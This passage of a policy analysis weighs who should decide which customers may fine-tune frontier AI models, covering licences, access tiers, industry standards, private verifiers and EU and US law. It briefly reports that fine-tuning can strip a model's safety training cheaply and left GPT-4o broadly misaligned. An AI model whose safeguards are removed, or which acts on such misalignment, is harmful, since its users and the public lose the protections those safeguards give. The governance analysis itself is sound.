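- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

Companies and regulators could each pass or fail this test. According to *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, enforcement may be voluntary or public. A developer could therefore publish its criteria, give written reasons and agree by contract to an outside appeal. The study also notes that the relevance condition narrows disagreement but does not end it. For example, fair-minded people might agree that an applicant's security record is relevant but disagree about whether its nationality is.

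A public body fails most plainly when it keeps its reasons secret, because applicants can't properly challenge reasons they never see. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified threshold behind the US government's early access to new models with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out officials' powers. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness but want a very strong presumption in its favour, because citizens have no democratic way to respond to secret decisions by officials who don't answer to them.

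A regulator that decides in secret can still be somewhat accountable if a court or parliamentary committee reviews its process behind closed doors. Without such review, a rejected applicant would be better protected if the decision belonged to a company that published its criteria and offered an outside appeal. However, the company could end its appeal scheme at any time, while a regulator would be bound by a statutory one until the law changed.

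Existing arrangements for governing AI vary in the same way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements using Bovens's definition of accountability and Pettit's definition of domination. The six include international nuclear inspection, which others have proposed as a model for AI.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Freedom from domination |
|---|---|---|---|
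| Sentencing software in US state courts | Strained | Strained | Strained |
| US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing |

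The US drug regulator scores well because it publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings and can withdraw a product. The British institute, which a minister created without legislation, can't compel a developer to do anything. Both are public bodies, so public status alone evidently doesn't explain the ratings.

Rost was the only rater, and the ratings cover the governance of AI systems in general rather than the choice of customers. The voluntary commitments also combine the weakest rules with the most capable models, so the ratings can't show which causes the failures. Developers have promised more outside scrutiny since Rost wrote. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. But the researchers found no developer that had yet described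 who outside the company could stop anything.

### Concentrated power and several centres of control

Howard mainly objects that a licensing system would itself concentrate power. It would give an "undemocratic licensing board" the final say over the most powerful technology, and that board could become the most powerful group in the world. People who want power would try to get onto the board or into the licensed companies, and established companies would gain because newcomers would need permission to compete with them.

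Howard was arguing against licences to build frontier models. Permission to fine-tune is a smaller power, since a rejected customer can still use the original model, but a single board that decided every application could favour friends and shut out rivals. Much of Howard's objection is to developers that keep full access for themselves and sell a restricted service, so it doesn't support the present system either. Howard would rather have open models, with governments regulating risky uses and holding those who cause harm liable. That suits a hospital, which is identifiable and already regulated, but does much less about an anonymous attacker, who may never be held liable, or about harm that money can't repair.

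Another reply is to divide the power among several partly independent centres, an arrangement political scientists call polycentric governance. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that different authorities can try different rules and learn faster what works, and that several veto points make the system harder to manipulate. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes making developers responsible for safety testing, deploying organizations for local monitoring, and regulators for standards and enforcement, with criticism from civil society. These are theoretical arguments, not measurements of how such systems perform.

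Some tasks still need a central body. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) relies on central institutions to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, including independent oversight bodies that can compel the production of evidence. This is compatible with divided control, because a body that can demand a company's records doesn't have to choose that company's customers.

Dividing control has costs, and they depend on how the division works. Suppose three bodies must all approve each application, each wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate applicants, and each misses 40% of malicious ones. If their mistakes are independent, then

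- legitimate applicants refused = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%
- malicious applicants approved = 0.4³ ≈ 6%

If the three bodies made mistakes independently, the extra vetoes would stop many more attackers but also nearly triple the wrongful refusals. But if all three relied on the developer's account of the same training file, they would tend to miss the same attackers, and the extra vetoes would add delay and little safety.

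Shared control can also make responsibility unclear. Bovens describes the problem of many hands, in which a decision passes through several organizations and outsiders can't tell whom to hold to account. The reverse is the problem of many eyes, in which one organization answers to several forums that apply different standards. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an outside supervisor needs oversight too, because it may depend on the company for information and expertise while the public struggles to judge its work. They would therefore settle in advance who pays, appoints and can dismiss the supervisor.

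Dividing the decision among several bodies is therefore better than having each of them make the whole decision. Each would be answerable for its own part, and none could control access alone.

### Who has the better claim to each part

A public authority has the best claim to set the eligibility criteria, because these criteria determine how much risk people outside the company must bear and for whose benefit. That is a political choice as well as a technical one. The authority also doesn't have to set the criteria within hours. The outcome can depend on who takes part. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* describes an experiment in which members of the public helped write principles for an Anthropic model. The resulting principles put more weight on impartiality and accessibility than the company's own version did. They governed the model's behaviour rather than access to it, but eligibility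 criteria involve similar choices.

Elected legislators do not have to write the technical details. Abiri would accept industry codes under a regulator's supervision, and a standards body could specify tests and security measures. RUSI's commentary acknowledges that standards processes are often slow and suggests first agreeing on minimum disclosures and published criteria. If the public criteria set only a minimum, developers would keep most of their freedom to choose customers.

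The host has a stronger claim to decide individual applications, because it has the evidence, can act quickly and need not share confidential files. If the host is not the developer, it may need information from the developer about the original model. Two kinds of application call for more outside involvement. When the applicant is a competitor, the developer has a conflict of interest and should at least have to give written reasons for a refusal. A later review also comes too late if a mistake could cause irreversible harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such decisions is meaningful only if someone can intervene beforehand, which supports requiring a second approval for the few most dangerous training jobs.

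The company's claim is weakest for reviewing decisions, because it would be judging its own conduct. The host should still be able to suspend a customized model immediately if it sees a danger, but an independent body should decide whether the suspension stands and hear complaints from rejected applicants. This body would need to see the training file and the reasons for the decision. It might not need the power to impose fines at first, since Bovens notes that ombudsmen often secure redress without formal sanctions. A developer could set up such a review by contract before any legislation, provided it could not dismiss the reviewer for ruling against it.

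## Proposed licences, public access tiers and common standards

If a public authority wrote the eligibility criteria for fine-tuning, someone would still have to apply them, collect evidence, punish breaches and pay for the work. Four designs divide these jobs differently: licences for developers, public access tiers, a common industry standard, and private verifiers licensed by government. Nearly all the proposals deal with building, releasing or using frontier models, so most would need extending to cover fine-tuning in any detail.

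### Licences for developers

A licensing regime forbids an activity unless a public authority permits it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper with co-authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies, proposed that developers should need a government licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly to build one. To get and keep the licence, a developer would have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, match the form of release to the risk, and reassess the model when new information appeared. A licence to build could also require protection against theft and a register of safety incidents. The regulator could demand information, inspect sites and revoke the licence. The white paper proposed licensing only for activities that might cause large-scale harm, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers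 out of proportion to the risk.

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, proposed licensing data centres as well as models. The most capable models could run only in licensed data centres, whose operators would have to meet standards for digital and physical security. The operators would also check who was using a model for sensitive purposes. Microsoft took this idea from the "Know Your Customer" rules in banking, under which banks verify identities, assess each customer's risk and watch for suspicious transactions. Microsoft left open whether the operator or the developer should collect and keep the customer's data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) likewise proposed that the US government make sure companies renting out computing power check their customers.

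Later proposals added stages. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggested that a data centre, a training run and a release could each need a licence, which the US Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency could issue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a gradual path in which developers would at first only notify the government of large training runs and later submit risk assessments. Eventually, regulators might approve training runs in advance and authorize risky releases based on independent tests. A developer that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips.

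The US initiatives of 2026 seem to rely more on outside evaluation than on licences. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". In September, six companies signed a joint commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

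These licensing proposals would all have to be extended to customers who fine-tune. In Belfield's scheme, fine-tuning appears as a remedy that a regulator might order a developer to carry out before release. Belfield also ties extra scrutiny to the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a customer's job would fall far below that. A standard estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

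Fine-tuning a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one eight-millionth of the threshold. To cover customers who fine-tune models, a licensing law would have to apply to every customized version of a licensed model, however little computing the customization took.

The regulator could make customer checks and tests of customized models a condition of the host's licence. The host would then still decide each application, and the regulator would rarely see one. Alternatively, the regulator could require customers to hold a licence too. The white paper cites a US precedent, the Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who hold or use certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, undergo security risk assessments and accept inspections. Licensing customers would give the regulator much more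 control, but also far more applications to process.

Critics mainly worry that licences protect established companies. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* pointed out in 2023 that Microsoft, which was calling for licences, had nearly 350 specialists in governing new technologies, and that few competitors could match this. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager reply in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the white paper of the same name, that the rules would probably affect only a handful of rich companies. The white paper adds that governments could subsidize smaller organizations, consult a wide range of interest groups and make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry.

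The first part of this reply doesn't apply to fine-tuning, where the applicants include hospitals, universities and start-ups. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model, but it could easily cost more than a fine-tuning job. Anderljung and colleagues also list regulatory capture among their open questions. Some of the white paper's co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and its summary calls readers' suspicion of company influence healthy.

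### Public access tiers

While licences govern what developers may do, Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want public rules on who else may have a given capability, and on what terms. They propose a three-tier model in which access narrows as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more likely to cause serious harm, and widens as its developer demonstrates its safety.

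| | Tier 1: AI for Learning | Tier 2: AI for Exploration | Tier 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education and training | Research, development and experiments | Work with the highest capability and the most serious consequences |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below frontier thresholds | At or near the frontier |
| Access | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Identified users, with stricter terms as capability rises | Vetted organizations and purposes |
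| Weights | Open | Open or restricted | Not available for public download |
| Records | None required | Users' identities and usage | Identities, full logs and the model's origin |

An assessor places a system in a tier by rating it on four axes:

- Capability covers the computing power used in training, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities. The dangerous-capability tests should count most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
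- Autonomy runs from level 0, a system that only answers prompts, to level 4, one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
- Domain consequence raises the tier of systems for fields such as biological design, defence, aviation and critical infrastructure.
- Usage and safety combines the developer's declared purpose, which sets a minimum tier, with evidence of how safely the system behaves, which determines how broad access can be within the tier.

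The system's tier is the highest that any axis indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

where T_C, T_A, T_D and T_S are the tiers for capability, autonomy, domain consequence, and usage and safety. Suppose a research assistant for designing biological molecules rates 2 on capability, 1 on autonomy, 3 on domain consequence and 2 on usage and safety. It belongs in Tier 3. The rule stops a developer from getting a powerful system into a lower tier by calling it educational. But it also makes the result sensitive to mistakes, because a single rating that is too high moves the whole system up. If a system really deserves a 2 on all four axes, and the assessor has an independent 5% chance of overrating each one, it will end up in Tier 3 about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

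Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign the tiers. Developers could do it themselves, which is fast but leaves no independent check. Regulators could set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, which would certify a system's tier from published evaluations and the developer's declarations. They have in mind national AI safety institutes, together with an international standards body that would publish the criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access. They compare this body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards.

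National AI safety institutes are usually government bodies, so they would be independent of developers but not necessarily of ministers. To enforce an access tier, they would also need legal powers, which the British institute lacks.

Toh and Jain say only that modification and fine-tuning depend on a system's tier. Presumably anyone could fine-tune a Tier 1 system, while a Tier 3 system would stay on its host's computers and only vetted organizations could customize it. A customized model could also belong in a higher tier than the original, for example after training on virology data, but they don't say who should rate customized models or when.

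Under Toh and Jain's proposal, if someone shows that a system's safeguards can be removed, the system gets the narrowest access its tier permits or moves up a tier provisionally. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. Read strictly, the provision could therefore push many Tier 2 models into Tier 3, where nobody may publish weights. That seems to go further than they intend, because Tier 2 is supposed to preserve the benefits of openness.

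The biggest gap for applicants is that Toh and Jain's tiers classify systems, not people. Tier 3 is for vetted organizations, but Toh and Jain give no detailed vetting criteria or appeals procedure, and don't say who would pay. They respond to the objection that restricting frontier models concentrates power by arguing that a broad Tier 2 and controlled access to Tier 3 for researchers and auditors would limit this concentration. They also accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish them anyway, so the tiers would make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

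### A common industry standard

Developers could instead agree on the criteria among themselves. Each host would still decide on the applications it receives, but all would ask for the same proof of identity and security and run the same tests. The companies would pay for this and could enforce the standard through contracts or membership rules. A government could later make it binding.

The obvious place to look for such an agreement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members broadly agree on which capabilities are dangerous. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), their thresholds for cyber risk centre on whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can carry out a complete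 attack without human help. The details vary, though. Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled attacker, while Meta describes outcomes such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network. The members also have no common definition of "significant" help to an attacker.

They have agreed on much less about customers. According to the report, deciding who qualifies as a trusted cybersecurity user is complex because applicants can forge credentials, people change employers, legitimate organizations can contain malicious insiders, and manual checks are hard to scale. The report also acknowledges that smaller organizations may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements and so lose access to useful AI. A vetting standard would have to solve these problems, and the report doesn't provide one.

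The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) is similarly permissive. It says that developers "may" restrict less guarded models to verified users, review their intended uses, and require them to follow good security practices. It suggests lighter monitoring for users who handle classified information. Each developer would write its own policy. The paper treats fine-tuning as a way to circumvent safeguards, not as a service with its own access rules. The Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, and none of their titles refers to customer vetting or access to fine-tuning.

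Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about weaknesses in safeguards, dangerous capabilities and threats, which may include potential attackers (*FMF Information Sharing*). One developer could warn the others about a suspicious organization. This helps stop an attacker who moves from host to host, but it doesn't help a legitimate applicant whom one host has already approved.

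*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the three companies were planning an authority modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private organization, funded partly by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI authority with similar powers could discipline a developer that ignored common criteria. It is unclear whether it would set criteria for customers, let alone for fine-tuning.

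The main weakness of an industry standard is that companies can write it to suit themselves. They might agree on expensive checks that smaller hosts can't afford, or on vague ones that leave every refusal to their discretion. One answer is to develop the standard in public, as Aspen Digital proposes for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It wants a public debate among the affected groups to produce best practices for granting access, in place of private, case-by-case choices. It cites the history of vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling software makers about security flaws before publishing them. Researchers and companies at first had no consistent rules for handling such flaws. The proposal covers the use of models, but fine-tuning would need a similar process that includes customers and people at risk from misuse.

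### Private verifiers licensed by government

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019. Under their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private companies to act as regulators. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these companies but can choose which. The regulators compete to achieve the outcomes at the lowest cost, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails. A government would have to extend the design to cover fine-tuning, for example by setting a maximum share of customized models that may fail a repeat safety test.

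*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the kind of work such verifiers might do. Outside auditors would use secure access to non-public information to compare a developer's systems and practices with relevant standards and check whether its safety claims are true. Unlike in a regulatory market, they wouldn't need a government licence or any power over individual customers. The proposal expressly covers some fine-tuning, because a company counts as a frontier developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, including by training an existing frontier model further. A customer that did this could be audited itself, but one that only trained a model to write in its house style presumably would not be.

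A licensed verifier could audit a sample of the host's fine-tuning decisions each year, which would be cheap and expose few customers' files. Or it could examine each application before training, which would cost more but catch more mistakes in time. Either way, it would need the training files, because Egler and colleagues' auditor caught far fewer malicious models without them.

Verifiers have an incentive to be lenient, because the companies they check choose and pay them. Proponents reply that a verifier would lose its licence, and so its whole business, if the government found bad results. This works well for common failures. Rare disasters are harder to police. Suppose one in every thousand models that a verifier approves is dangerous, and the government re-examines 100 of them. Even with a perfect test, the chance of finding at least one dangerous model is

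1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

so the careless verifier would pass about nine times in ten. The government would also have to inspect how verifiers work, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to buy from them. It might assign verifiers at random as well, or pay them from a common fund, at the price of weakening the competition that regulatory markets depend on.

People also disagree about how much the public would learn from such checks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* cites an October 2026 Reuters report on a dispute over what independent reviews of AI companies should make public.

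### A vaccine firm's application

To illustrate the practical differences, suppose a small vaccine firm has years of unpublished data on which ingredients harmed cells or laboratory animals. It wants to use the data to fine-tune a frontier model to predict which new formulations will be toxic, so that it can drop them before animal tests. A host offers fine-tuning for a suitable model. The data would be valuable to a competitor, and the fine-tuned model could be dangerous because someone could use it to look for toxic substances.

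Under company discretion, the application has four steps:

1. The firm proves its identity and explains its purpose.
2. It uploads the toxicity data, and the host screens the file.
3. The host trains the customized model and tests it.
4. The host lets the firm use the model or blocks it.

For the first step, the host might borrow from existing checks on users of cyber models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks individual applicants' government ID and, from September 2026, requires them to log in with a physical security key. The host could also turn down the fine-tuning request and offer vetted use instead. *Frontier Mitigations* gives the example of a model that discusses pathogens more freely with verified medical researchers working on vaccines. Such a model might answer more of the firm's questions, but it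 would not be trained on the firm's data.

The four designs change who takes part in these steps and who is responsible afterwards. Where a proposal does not address fine-tuning, the table shows its most natural extension.

| Arrangement | Who sees the toxicity data | Who can refuse | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | The host | The host, for almost any reason | The host, under its contract with the firm and general law |
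| Licensed developer | The host, and the regulator during an inspection or appeal | The host; the regulator too if the licence requires advance approval | The host to the regulator, and the regulator to the courts and legislature |
| Public access tiers | The host, and the evaluation body if it rates the customized model | The body that administers access, and the host | The firm for misuse; unsettled for a mistake by the evaluation body |
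| Industry standard | The host, and the standards body during an audit | The host, under the common criteria | The host to the standards body |
| Licensed private verifier | The host and the verifier | The verifier and the host | The verifier, which can lose its licence, and the host |

Under company discretion, the host might see a file full of toxic compounds, refuse at the second step and give no useful reason. The firm could try another host. If the host approved the request and an employee of the firm later misused the model, the victims might find no document saying who is liable. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, found this gap in programmes that give academics access to frontier AI. Of ten programmes, nine stated eligibility criteria, but between five and seven did not say who was liable. Those programmes mostly concern use. Liability would be harder to assign for a customized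 model, since both the host's model and the firm's data would shape its behaviour.

If the developer were licensed, the firm would go through the same four steps, but the regulator would have written some of the tests. A licence condition might require the host to check whether any model trained on toxicity data helps users make poisons, and a host that skipped the test could lose its licence. The firm's data would stay with the host unless something went wrong. But if the regulator insisted on approving biological projects in advance, it would need the data, or a detailed account of it, before training could start.

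Under access tiers, the evaluation body would already have placed the original model in Tier 3. The firm would have to show that it was a suitable organization with a legitimate need. The customized model would probably be in Tier 3 too, since it concerns a hazardous area of biology. Under the highest-axis rule, the firm's good purpose couldn't lower that rating. If the firm failed the vetting, it could use a Tier 2 model instead, but that might be too weak for the task.

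A common standard would make the application more predictable, since the firm could read the criteria beforehand and prepare one set of documents. But if the standard included a badly written criterion, such as one excluding firms without a full-time security officer, every participating host would turn this firm away. Under company discretion, some host might have judged its security adequate.

With licensed verifiers, the firm would show its data to a specialist, perhaps one with toxicologists on staff, who would understand the data better than a general AI company would. The specialist would recommend tests, examine the customized model and issue a certificate. If the specialist refused, the firm could apply to another verifier, but an attacker could do the same. A shared record of refusals would reduce this risk, provided it also recorded successful appeals.

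### Identity credentials that applicants can reuse

If the vaccine firm applied to three hosts, it might have to prove three times that it exists, who runs it and who may sign for it. A large drug company can assign staff to this, but a small firm may give up. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) proposes identity checks that people and organizations can reuse across services. Kurz uses "capability" to mean any act that a service controls, such as making a payment or signing a contract, so applying the idea to AI models extends it.

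The proposal separates the evidence of who someone is from the decision about what they may do. A credential would record each fact about the firm along with its source. The firm's own statement that it works on vaccines would count for less than confirmation from a public register. Each host would decide which facts it needed and how strong the evidence for each had to be. A host might accept an email address for access to a small model but require a confirmed legal name, a verified signatory and a recent biosafety approval for fine-tuning a frontier model.

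Kurz also limits how far an organization can be trusted by how well a service has identified the people acting for it. For a given act,

level of the organization ≤ max over authorized groups of (min over the members of the group)

Suppose the firm's chief scientist has an identity level of 3 and its finance director a level of 2. If both must sign the fine-tuning contract, the firm can only reach level 2, because the lower level applies. If either may sign alone, the firm can reach level 3 by having the chief scientist sign. A shell company with no identified person behind it could not act at all.

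Each time a host relied on the credential, it would record what the credential showed, which law applied and how the parties divided liability, which would help to trace mistakes later. A host could also require recent confirmation that the signatory still works for the firm, which would partly address the Frontier Model Forum's concern about people changing employers. Malicious insiders would still pass these checks, and someone who stole a widely accepted credential could try it at several hosts.

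Reusable credentials would therefore make the first step of an application easier under any of the designs, and would help small applicants most. They wouldn't guarantee approval, because each host would keep its own conditions and the host or verifier would still have to examine the toxicity data and test the customized model each time.

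## What existing law and official guidance decide

The main AI laws in the EU and the United States don't specify who may fine-tune a frontier model, though export controls can keep a model from particular people or countries. These AI laws place duties on the companies that develop models and let those companies choose their customers. A customer that fine-tunes a model takes on duties of its own only in unusual cases. It then has to document and test the customized model, but it doesn't need a permit to create it.

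### When a customer becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must generally document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks.

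The Act recognizes that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but it doesn't specify when the customer becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to fill this gap. Under the guidelines, a customer becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for such a change is

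operations used to modify the model > ⅓ × operations used to train the original

If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a customer to become a provider is 10²⁵. A customer who fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations uses a thousandth of that, and so doesn't become a provider under this test. To reach the threshold with a 200-billion-parameter model, a customer would need over 8 trillion tokens of training data, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 coding tasks.

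If customers neither know nor can estimate how much computing went into the original model, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, for models with systemic risk, and at a third of 10²³ operations for other general-purpose models. A customer who couldn't estimate the computing used to train the example model would therefore face a lower threshold than one who could, but it would still be over 300 times higher than 10²² operations.

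A customer that exceeded the threshold would have to document its changes, summarize the data it added and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume the customized model did too, and the customer would take on the notification and safety duties.

When a customer has a hosted model fine-tuned, it isn't clear whether the customer or the host counts as the modifier. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment, in which control over the weights may be an important factor. The host may count as the modifier because it runs the training and keeps the weights. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later official FAQ also links responsibility to operational control of the resulting system. OpenAI would probably remain responsible if it fine-tuned its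 own model for a hospital. If Microsoft fine-tuned OpenAI's model for the hospital instead, each of the three could have reason to argue that one of the others is responsible.

The closest the guidelines come to a rule about who may modify a model is in their conditions for open-source releases. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some paperwork if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. They can still verify users for safety reasons, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But models with systemic risk don't qualify, so a frontier developer can't get the exemption by meeting this condition.

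The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a customer far below the threshold can be fairly confident that the Commission won't treat it as a provider.

### Small changes that carry large risks

The Commission chose computing power as the test because it is reasonably easy to estimate and using it avoids placing duties on the many small companies that adapt models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test now, but expects more to do so as customers use more computing power.

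The weakness of this test is that risk doesn't depend only on the amount of training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research by Davidson and colleagues on cheap ways to improve finished models. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If cost is roughly proportional to the computation used, fine-tuning the example model at that cost would take under 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a thirtieth of what the Commission's test requires.

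Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, make a similar objection, citing emergent misalignment. They consider three rules:

- Treat every fine-tune as substantial unless tests show that the model's risks are materially unchanged. This follows the Act's risk-based logic, but many customers couldn't afford the tests.
- Treat small fine-tunes as insubstantial. This is cheap and predictable, but lets some dangerous changes through.
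- Keep the computing threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured look at what could go wrong. Either a large amount of computing or a major risk would make the customer a provider.

Hacker and Holweg prefer the third rule. Under it, a factory that fine-tunes a model on well-kept machine data would usually stay a customer, while a company that trains a chatbot on hate speech would become a provider, however little computing it used. The rule tracks risk more closely than the Commission's does, but it relies on customers to foresee the risks, which Chen and colleagues' forecasting experiment showed is difficult. The consequence scan would probably catch training data on an obviously dangerous subject and miss many cases where harmless-looking data weakened a model's refusals.

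Other parts of EU law do depend on what a model is for. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company using a general-purpose chatbot to screen job candidates becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system, even without fine-tuning. The duties for such uses will apply from December 2027, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown. The update also describes a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had to comply with the ban by 2 December 2026. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would criminalize AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material.

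These bans show that legislators can forbid some customized models without judging who is trustworthy enough to make them. That works when nobody has a good reason to make the product, but not for a toxicity model that a vaccine firm needs and a poisoner could misuse.

### Vetted users in the EU's code of practice

Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the official *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or in another adequate way. The code's safety chapter mentions vetted access only in a list of example safeguards. A developer might, for instance, limit a model to vetted users at first and widen access as experience accumulates. The chapter doesn't define a vetted user or give rejected customers a way to appeal, and a developer may choose different safeguards.

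The Code is stricter about results. Companies that sign it may put a model on the market only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The safeguards must withstand attacks, including by fine-tuning. The companies' testers must be at least as good as likely misusers at drawing out a model's abilities. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

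This could affect whether a developer offers fine-tuning at all. Signatories must update their risk report when a model's capabilities or tendencies, or the ways people can use it, change enough to undermine the case for its safety. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must complete a full assessment before customers get the changed model. Opening a frontier model to fine-tuning could well count as such a change. The AI Office would then see the developer's reasons for offering fine-tuning, but it wouldn't see or decide each customer's application.

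Signatories to the Code do have to publish selection criteria for one group, the independent evaluators who examine models already on the market. Unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Since signatories already have to publish criteria for such sensitive access, extending the requirement to fine-tuning customers would be a modest change. However, there would be many more applicants, and the criteria would have to cover commercial purposes as well as research.

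### What the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can request information, obtain access to models for testing, require a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and its customized versions before then.

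In an official notice, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases the dialogues can't settle. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, if a provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them legally binding.

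The Commission could therefore influence who fine-tunes a frontier model without a new law. Suppose it found that a fine-tuning service made it too easy to remove safeguards against biological misuse. It could require the developer to reduce the risk, and the developer might offer to accept only customers with a verified identity and a biosafety officer. If the Commission made that offer binding, it could enforce those eligibility requirements. A hospital that the developer then refused would have no obvious way to appeal, because the developer's commitment would be to the Commission and would not give the hospital a right to the service.

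### US state laws, federal bills and NIST's guidance

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards that total, but a customer becomes a frontier developer only if it uses that much computing itself. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer releasing a new frontier model must also publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The law doesn't require the developer to fine-tune the model for anyone, or to refuse anyone.

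SB 53 could still make a company's own rules enforceable. If a large developer promised in its framework to fine-tune its most dangerous models only for vetted customers, it would have to keep that promise or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It could change the framework, but would have to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. This gives the public a way to hold companies to their criteria, although the companies still write them.

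New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls a first among the states. An auditor could presumably check whether a developer had followed its own vetting rules, but would be reviewing past decisions rather than making new ones.

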